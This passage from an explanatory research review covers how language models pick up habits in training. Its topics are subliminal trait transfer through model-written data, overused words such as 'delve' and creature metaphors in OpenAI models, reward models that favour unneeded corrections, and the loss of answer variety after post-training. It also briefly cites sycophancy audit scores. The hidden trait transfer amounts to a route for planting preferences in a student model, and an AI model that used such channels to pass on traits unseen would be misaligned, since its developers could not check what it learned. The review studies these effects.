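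Most tests in which the teacher and student start from different models have found little or no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction, and no preference rose by more than 1.3 points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and students were trained on those answers. A student that started from the same model as the teacher improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a variant of the experiment. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

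Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that sharing starting parameters helps transfer but is not strictly necessary. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. A student passed their test if it named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed, with a median rise in that probability of 35.3 percentage points. When the two shared starting parameters but had read the data in a different order, 47% passed, with a median rise of 6.0 points. When both differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. These medians leave out the students that failed, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker.

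### Is the effect an artifact of one training method?

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter freely, but many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA freezes each parameter matrix W and trains a correction BA that is added to it. B has r columns and A has r rows, so when r, called the rank, is small, training can change the matrix in only a few directions.

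*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on this restriction. In experiments with Qwen, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the hidden instructions that come before a user's question. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions were the same as in training. Without any instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. But the strongest results of Cloud and colleagues came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's method, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there.

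Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank rather than at intermediate ranks. With about 26,000 number lists, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. These figures are best cases, since the researchers reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

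Transfer did not require LoRA, though. Penalties that keep the parameters small or close to their starting values also strengthened it. Full fine-tuning could produce transfer too, but needed orders of magnitude more distinct examples than LoRA at rank 2. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, but two of their findings still suggest that the effect is limited. Full fine-tuning on a modest amount of data transfers little, and a trait that appears under one set of hidden instructions may disappear under another. The first finding is only partly reassuring, because large developers can have far more than 26,000 model-written examples.

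It is also unclear which training methods would prevent the transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reduced it with a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's, applied most strongly early in training. Feng and colleagues found that a similar penalty in preference tuning made transfer stronger. The two groups used different data and training methods, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for other data or methods.

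### When developers train on one another's outputs

Hidden transfer should be strongest when a developer generates data with a copy of the model it is about to train, or when several developers build on the same open model. A developer who trains on a competitor's answers usually starts from a different base model, and the experiments with numbers suggest that there would be little hidden transfer in that case.

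Answers in ordinary language can transmit more. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which preferences passed between model families through everyday answers, even after a filter removed every direct reference to them. Later researchers found faint traces of the preferences in those answers, and people and models could often identify these traces by reading the text. Such traces would affect any student model that learns from text.

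A student model can pick up a teacher model's habits by imitating its answers, without any hidden signal. If the teacher compares the immune system to an army in nine answers out of ten, a student trained on those answers will probably learn to do the same, just as students can copy the structure of a teacher's reasoning.

Two assistants from different companies may therefore share a metaphor without having learned it from the same human text. One may have learned it from the other's answers, or both from a third model's. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by comparing the finished assistants, but they could test the teacher's influence by training copies of one base model on different teachers' answers to the same questions and checking whether the metaphor changes with the teacher.

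## Why do models overuse particular words and images?

Readers noticed that models overuse certain words and images before anyone could explain why. "Delve" became more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, and some later OpenAI models kept comparing things to goblins. The leading explanation is that people slightly prefer answers with certain words, reward models score those answers slightly higher, and training turns the preference into a habit.

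### How to measure overuse

The usual measure of overuse is a ratio,

ρ(w) = f_model(w) / f_human(w),

where f_model(w) is how often the word w appears in model text and f_human(w) is how often it appears in human text. The result depends heavily on which human text the researcher chooses. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of medical papers, and counted words in these and in several human corpora. Four of the words show the problem (occurrences per million words):

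| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | Human medical abstracts | Human preprint abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | 4,416.8 | 4,775.7 | 49.0 | 131.5 | 23.0 |
| delves | 183.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| realm | 10.7 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |

How much a model appears to overuse a word depends on the human writing it is compared with. ChatGPT's medical abstracts use "patients" slightly less often than human ones do, but about 190 times as often as Wikipedia does, because medical papers are about patients. "Boasts" is about 34 times as common in ChatGPT's abstracts as in human ones, but news writers use it more than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT overuses "delves" compared with all of these sources, by a factor of about 57 to about 570.

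The human text therefore has to match the model's text in subject and genre. It should also predate about 2022, because newer "human" text may contain a lot of model writing. Even with a good match, ratios for rare words are unreliable, since one or two extra occurrences in the human text can halve them.

### Habits that most models share

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had 67 models write stories and listed the 120 words each model overused most. To exclude words from a single story, such as a character's name, they counted only words that appeared in response to at least three prompts. "Flickered" was on 66 of the 67 lists, "gaze" on 54 and "whispered" on 46.

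Part of this agreement comes from the baseline. Paech and colleagues compared single words in the stories with a general word-frequency list, and human novelists also write "whispered" more often than people do in general. Some other words, such as "containment" and "addendum", which were on about three quarters of the lists, probably come from the prompts the models shared.

The results for phrases are more convincing, because the researchers compared them with human fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. They first removed common words, so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper". This phrase was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7% of the models. One Mistral model produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. Old public-domain books may lack some modern clichés, but that can hardly explain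 a phrase appearing about once per prompt.

The most extreme ratio in the study is for the name Elara, which Google's Gemma 3 12B used 85,513 times as often as the human baseline. The ratio is so large mainly because people hardly ever use the name. Gemma does overuse it, but the ratio is a poor measure of how many of its stories include an Elara.

Related models had more similar lists of overused words than unrelated models did, so developers' choices matter. But no single developer's choice can explain a word that nearly all models overuse. The models may have learned such a word from the same human fiction, from evaluators with similar tastes, or from one another's outputs, and a survey of finished models can't separate these causes.

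### The search for the cause of "delve"

Juzek and Ward tried to separate them for scientific English. In a collection of 26.7 million medical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They listed 50 words whose use had jumped for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron", and kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused.

Pretraining text seemed an unlikely source, because most of the 21 words were much rarer in all the human corpora than in ChatGPT's abstracts. A newspaper column had suggested that "delve" came from the English of workers, for example in Nigeria, who rate answers for AI companies. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English. But the test was weak, because the sample for most varieties has only about a million words, and a word like "delves" might not appear in it.

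They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the base model, ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones (1.633 and 1.616, where lower means more predictable). For the chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings, ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable (0.886 and 1.051). This suggests that post-training contributes to the overuse, but ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than the 21 words, so the gap may have other causes.

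If human ratings caused the overuse, people should prefer texts with these words. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT. In the pairs used to test this, one abstract contained at least three of the 21 words and the other contained none. Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). When the first sentence contained "delve", participants preferred the other version by roughly 58% to 42%. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

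This result doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT, which the people who rated answers for the first ChatGPT could not have done. Their method also made some abstracts worse, because ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" even when the paper made no such comparison.

### A small preference for certain words

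In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) repeated the test with better materials. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from before ChatGPT. Instruct used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, although the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human endings of the same abstracts.

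For the rating experiment, Instruct wrote 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers. Juzek and Ward scored each abstract by how many Instruct-favoured words it had, then paired high-scoring and low-scoring abstracts of about the same length. This time no model had to force words into a text. They threw out every abstract that contained one of the 21 words from the first study, so that participants wouldn't react to "delve". They recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Of these participants, 90% were in Africa.

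Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the ratings, mostly because participants had failed attention checks, which left 4,039. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of these. This is significant in a simple test (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they report whether the share differs significantly from zero, not from 50%. The same figures put the share only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would not normally count as significant.

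If the preference is real, training could still amplify it greatly. Under the reward formula for reinforcement learning, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds of the preferred kind of text by about 2.6 with a penalty of b = 0.1. But participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. They may have recognised it as a chatbot word, or raters' preferences may not explain its increase.

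The comparison of the two Llama versions does not establish the cause either, because Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning and safety tuning. Juzek and Ward rule these out as causes mainly because nobody has linked them to word overuse. They did not train models with and without human preferences to compare them. Their two studies make human ratings a plausible but unproven cause of the overuse of "delve" and similar words.

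### Evaluators that reward an unneeded correction

Developers now use models for much of the rating, and a model's preferences are easier to test thoroughly. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested models' preferences for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers.

The construction is a normal way to correct a mistake. If a user reports that a faster processor didn't help, it makes sense to answer that the bottleneck is the disk, not the processor. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the correction is pointless. Peng and colleagues classified 307 uses in the models' answers by whether the context called for a correction. Only 1.3% were wrong or misleading, but 52.8% were unnecessary. In human writing, 33.3% were unnecessary, though that figure is based on 33 uses. A Claude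 model labelled the uses, and the researchers audited its labels.

They then gave five reward models, which score answers during training, two versions of each answer: the original and one reordered to "Y, not X". Where the correction was unnecessary, three of the models preferred the original in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. The first three still preferred the original when another model had rated the two versions equally good.

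Two general-purpose models, used as judges, also compared the original with a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored corrections that nothing in the context had prompted at 0.63, and GPT-6.1-sol scored them at 0.52. Both scored the construction just as high in these cases as when the context did call for a correction. A model trained on such scores would learn to write "not X, but Y" more often without learning when to use it. Peng and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning tended to make the construction more frequent in open models.

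### The goblins in OpenAI's models

The best documented case of a reward changing a model's imagery comes from OpenAI, which had access to its own training records. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of a habit that had spread across several versions of its models.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

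The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most mentions of "goblin" came from responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with a hidden instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response without it.

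The instruction alone could explain part of that gap, so OpenAI also looked at the training. It used its coding tool Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with either word, though OpenAI doesn't say how much higher.

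The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, mentions might double from 78 to 156 per 100,000 responses with the instruction, but from 1 to 2 without it. Because responses without the instruction made up 97.5% of the total, even a low rate meant that many more users saw goblins.

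OpenAI thinks a loop made the habit stronger:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain creature words.
3. The model writes such answers more often during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers put some of the model's answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns the habit again from those examples, now without any connection to the Nerdy reward.

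OpenAI found many uses of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, its next model. It also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. The released model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans mentions of goblins and other animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

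OpenAI's evidence is much stronger than any comparison of finished models could give, because the company could see which reward favoured the creatures and follow the habit during training. But it didn't report the most direct test, training the same model again without the reward. Creature mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy instruction, which could mean that the habit spread from one setting to the other or that some other part of training favoured creatures everywhere. Goblin mentions fell after Nerdy was gone, but they would have fallen whatever caused the habit, since two thirds of them had come from Nerdy responses. For GPT-5.5, the old reward signal and the fine-tuning data are both possible causes, and the published figures can't separate them.

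The account also comes from OpenAI itself. The company didn't release the training data or the underlying counts, so outsiders can't check the percentages or tell how common mentions of goblins were before they rose by 175%. It didn't report how often a model trained after the fixes mentions goblins, either.

### How much of the public discussion rests on measurement?

Few people who complain about a model's verbal tics have access to training records or keep their prompts. *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 public discussions and 13 research papers available as of 1 October 2026. Many of the posts lack complete prompts and outputs. One user wrote that GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier models, but gave no full example. A GitHub report about wordy Claude models included prompts, outputs and scripts,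 but it mixed different settings.

The research papers use better methods but mostly test older models. Developers' figures often measure something other than repeated words and images. For example, Anthropic reports that its automated audit scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy (unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology) on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies release models faster than researchers can produce comparable measurements of them.

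The first version of their own paper, from April 2026, offered such a measurement, ranking eight models by a "Verbal Tic Index" based on 160,000 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worst at 0.590 and DeepSeek V3.2 was best at 0.295. The October version assigns no common score and instead proposes how future studies should measure tics. There are good reasons not to rely on the April ranking, which used sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit as the human baseline for tasks as different as programming and emotional support. The April text also describes Claude Opus 4.7 as the least sycophantic model, but the table gives DeepSeek V3.2 a lower sycophancy score.

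### A changed word or a changed concept?

Many overused words seem to affect only a text's style. In one of Juzek and Ward's pairs, the first abstract "delves into" the effects of blood pressure on spinal injuries and the second "explores" them, but the two verbs mean the same thing here.

Training can also remove such words without much effect on a model's abilities. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid between 2,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases. Where the model would have begun one of them, training lowered the probability of its first token and raised that of several alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the model might learn to prefer Nadia or Freya to Elara. This removed 83% to 92% of the overused patterns. The model's score on school mathematics stayed within about a point of its original 88.8%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell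 by three points at most. But in the example, training changes the princess's name and not the choice to begin with a princess. Wu and colleagues point out that a list of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments.

A newer model can use one overused word less often and still overuse others. In Juzek and Ward's medical abstracts, "delves" fell from 183 times per million words with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. The newer model's abstracts were no closer to human vocabulary in this respect, which tracking "delve" alone would not have shown.

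Overusing "not X, but Y" affects more than wording, because an unneeded correction changes what an answer is about. It introduces a view that nobody had put forward and then rejects it. A reader may then think that many people believe X.

With the creature metaphors too, GPT-5.5 probably learned to use a kind of image rather than just particular words. The reward audit covered goblins and gremlins, but the model also overused trolls, ogres, raccoons and pigeons. An image can imply a cause. Calling a fault in a program a "gremlin" suggests that it comes and goes for no reason, whereas calling it "a worn part" suggests that somebody neglected it. OpenAI counted the creatures but didn't report whether the model's explanations also gave different causes when it used them.

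## Does post-training narrow the range of ideas a model offers?

A model can vary its wording and still offer the same idea every time. If asked ten times why a shop closed, it might name online competition in eight answers before post-training and in all ten afterwards, with each answer worded differently. Counting overused words would not reveal this narrowing. Researchers who study diversity collapse, the fall in variety among a model's answers after post-training, therefore try to compare what the answers mean.

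### How to measure variety

The usual method is to ask a model the same question many times and compute a sentence embedding for each answer. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The simplest measure of variety is the mean distance between answers,

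D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers).

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers,

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of answers. If the answers fall into groups that have nothing in common, and the answers within each group are identical, the λᵢ are simply the groups' shares.

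Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of 16 answers compare the immune system to an army and 4 compare it to a gardener. Of the 120 pairs of answers, 48 combine an army with a gardener. If the two kinds of answer had nothing in common, D would be 48/120 = 0.40 and V about 1.75. But both kinds explain the immune system, so their embeddings will be fairly similar. If that similarity is 0.7, D falls to 0.12 and V to about 1.4, although the model still uses both metaphors as often as before. A low score doesn't prove that a model offers only one idea. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

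### Simulated people and real people

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) reports an early direct test of whether post-training narrows a model's concepts. It starts from the problem that simple measures of variety can't show whether people who give many different answers have different concepts or share one vague concept and guess.

In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", and had chosen again in a second round. If people have different concepts, one person's two choices should be closer together than the choices of two different people. For each word, the score is the average over people of

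|gap between a person's own choices − gap between different people's choices| / √2.

For example, if a person's two colours for "fame" are 10 units apart and different people's colours are 30 units apart, that person contributes 20/√2, or about 14, to the score. If everyone guesses from the same concept, the score is 0 because the two gaps are then equal. Real people scored 15.82.

Murthy and colleagues asked models to give a colour code for each of 199 words, and simulated 150 people with each model. In one version, the prompt described a person's race, gender, home town, age and job. Other versions put an unrelated or scrambled sentence before the question, or raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model draws tokens. No model's answers varied nearly as much as people's. For example, people chose many different colours for "fame", while the models mostly chose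 gold.

One study compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models built from the same base. One model in each pair had preference tuning or reinforcement learning on preferences, and the other usually had only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-trained model usually scored similarly or lower. A regression estimated the average effect of preference training at −0.495. If that figure is in the same units as the human score of 15.82, preference training accounts for very little of the gap between models and people.

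The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, with similar questions about American politicians. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population has more than one concept of each word. For people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 0.08 on average. The models' answers generally suggested no more concepts of politicians than of animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train models to be especially careful about politics.

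The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but they rarely formed groups that disagreed consistently, so much of their disagreement was probably noise. A few models without preference training reached the human level on this task, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that no model did.

The evidence about preference training is weaker than the evidence from comparing models with people. Murthy and colleagues excluded two models that gave too many invalid colour codes, which left three complete pairs in the colour test. In two of those pairs, a different organisation had fine-tuned each model, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap. One of those two pairs, based on Google's Gemma, also went against the trend when the temperature changed.

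### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Olmo 3 has open checkpoints, so researchers can measure variety after every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring variety, so the results cover only final answers.

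The table gives the change in D at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over the tasks.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

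Karouzos and colleagues link the steep first drop to the fine-tuning data. The Think model learned from the reasoning traces of two teacher models, while the Instruct model's data came from more sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. Imitating only two teachers could well make a model's answers more alike.

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Instruct's 38% loss therefore doesn't show how much variety a base model would lose if it were fine-tuned on broader data. The broader data may have caused the increase, but a second round of fine-tuning on other data might also restore some variety. Instruct's data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software tools. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of the base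 model on answers to the same questions, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from many. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers, but leave direct tests of the data to future work. Even if they are right about the teachers, the final gain was small because preference tuning removed much of the variety Instruct had regained.

The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because their training changed them so little. They answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's. However, reinforcement learning can also narrow answers a great deal. On a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost roughly half of the base model's variety. On school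 mathematics, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of it.

### Varied words, similar meanings

The stories are the clearest example of wording becoming more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On a length-adjusted scale from 0 to 1 that counts different word sequences, the base model's stories scored 0.23 and Think's scored 0.80. But the mean distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge model still chose Think's stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so most readers who ask for one story would probably be better off with Think.

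Wording became less varied on some tasks. The score for variety of wording fell from 0.45 to 0.32 on school mathematics, and it also fell on two sets of programming problems.

Variety of meaning also fell sharply on some questions with no agreed answer. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects. This was close to its largest loss, about 80% on one of the summarisation tasks. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that checks whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, compared with 1.09 for the base model. Think's answers therefore had similar embeddings but still contradicted one another. The model may be arguing for different positions or may just be inconsistent, and the classifier's scores don't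 distinguish between these possibilities.

The same uncertainty applies to default explanations. Two answers about why a shop closed can have the same structure, tone and most of the same words, even if one gives rent as the cause and the other gives online competition. Their embeddings would be close together, so D might not reflect the difference. D could also stay high after one of these causes had disappeared from the answers, if the remaining answers varied in other ways. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures show how far the answers have narrowed but not which perspectives are missing.

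Switching off the reasoning trace does not restore variety on most tasks. Outside the three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's average D was 0.118 both with and without a trace. On summaries, D rose from 0.115 to 0.237 without the trace, recovering about half of what post-training had removed. Karouzos and colleagues write that variety returned in no case, but their table contradicts this. The summaries also got worse. On one task, the judge model chose Think's summary over a reference summary in 38% of comparisons with the trace and 12.5% without it. Some of the added variety may therefore come from bad summaries.

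### Lost mistakes or lost ideas?

Losing variety is harmless if the lost answers were wrong. A model that answers a sum with 12, 14 and 17 has more variety than one that always answers 12, but nobody would miss the mistakes. For tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed D twice, over all answers and over the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

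(fall in D over correct answers) / (fall in D over all answers).

On school mathematics, the base model scored 0.172 for variety across all answers and 0.135 across correct ones. The final Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Variety fell by 0.121 across all answers and by 0.085 across correct ones, so about 70% of the loss was among correct answers.

The study reports somewhat lower shares for mathematics, 57% to 64%. It reports 83% for following detailed instructions, and for two sets of programming problems, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The same calculation with the final Think model's figures gives 95% for instructions and 65% for MBPP. The published shares may be averages over more models, but the difference for MBPP changes the conclusion. At 65%, most of what was lost was mistakes, while at the published 38%, most of it was alternatives.

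Another weakness of the calculation is that it can use a question only if a model answers it correctly at least twice. The base model does this for fewer questions than the trained models do. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts, so its measured variety among correct answers there comes from a few problems, probably the easiest.

Variety among correct answers has practical value. Taking the most frequent of many answers is a common way to improve accuracy, and it helps more if the attempts fail in different ways. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its trace and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Embeddings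 of final answers show little about how a model reached them, so these results do not establish which reasoning strategies training removed.

### Do different models converge?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people often can't make up for one model's narrow range of ideas by asking several models, because the models resemble one another. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model, reporting on 25 models in detail.

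Answers from the same model were very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising for models from one developer. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 should come from one model if each model produced distinct ideas.

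In the best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings, the answers appeared to form two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that post-training made them similar. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest several possibilities, including shared pretraining data and models being trained on one another's outputs. They did find one way post-training could contribute. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Training with a reward model that scores one of several equally good answers higher would make a model give that answer more often.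 However, correlations usually fall when researchers keep only items with similar ratings, because there is less variation to predict, so the drop alone is weak evidence that reward models are especially bad at judging such answers.

### What the reanalysis disputes

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used new answers from 15 newer models and the original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

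They first disputed that the answers formed two groups. The two-dimensional plots of their new answers showed only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, and clustering methods that used the full embeddings found more than two groups at nearly every setting. They then had a Claude model label what each answer compared time to. Of the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. Of the new answers, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. These shares can add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

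The answers therefore contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. This corrects the example but hardly weakens the worry about narrow ideas, because answers are less varied when nine out of ten mention a river than when they form two large groups. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but add that time is an unusually favourable example for showing this, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

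Their second objection matters more. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with a baseline of about 0.11, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. But two answers about time share a subject and a format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. So two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 even if one describes time as a river and the other as a thief.

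Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the original pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared were above 0.8, still two to three times the share in this stricter baseline of pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is harder to interpret because nobody knows what number to expect from 25 models with different ideas. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

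Some of the dispute concerns wording that differs between versions of *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the claim that the answers "form just two primary clusters" and the conclusion that solutions are needed in training. Another version describes two visually prominent regions, calls the unrelated pairs only a reference for the scale, and treats training as one part of a broader solution.

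### Can a different prompt restore the variety?

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether users or developers can get more variety without retraining. They reworded the request in five ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images or asking it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. With the poet instruction, the effective number of directions in which the answers differed, calculated much like the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models.

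The effect on ideas was smaller. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Those answers may contain new ideas or just obscure writing. The researchers did not test whether the reworded requests gave better or worse metaphors.

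Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a finished model generates its answers cannot by itself fix diversity collapse. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because the only such change they tested was turning off the reasoning trace. The rare metaphors in the reanalysis show that post-trained models can still produce alternatives. Even so, most users will simply ask for a metaphor about time, and most of them will get one that compares time to a river.

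People might give similar answers, since comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus. Neither study has usable answers from people to the same requests, so researchers can't yet judge whether models are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Human answers also wouldn't show how much post-training contributes to the similarity between models. To find out, researchers could collect metaphors for time from several base models and their post-trained versions, and compare how often rivers appear in each set.

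## Where do a model's reasoning habits come from?

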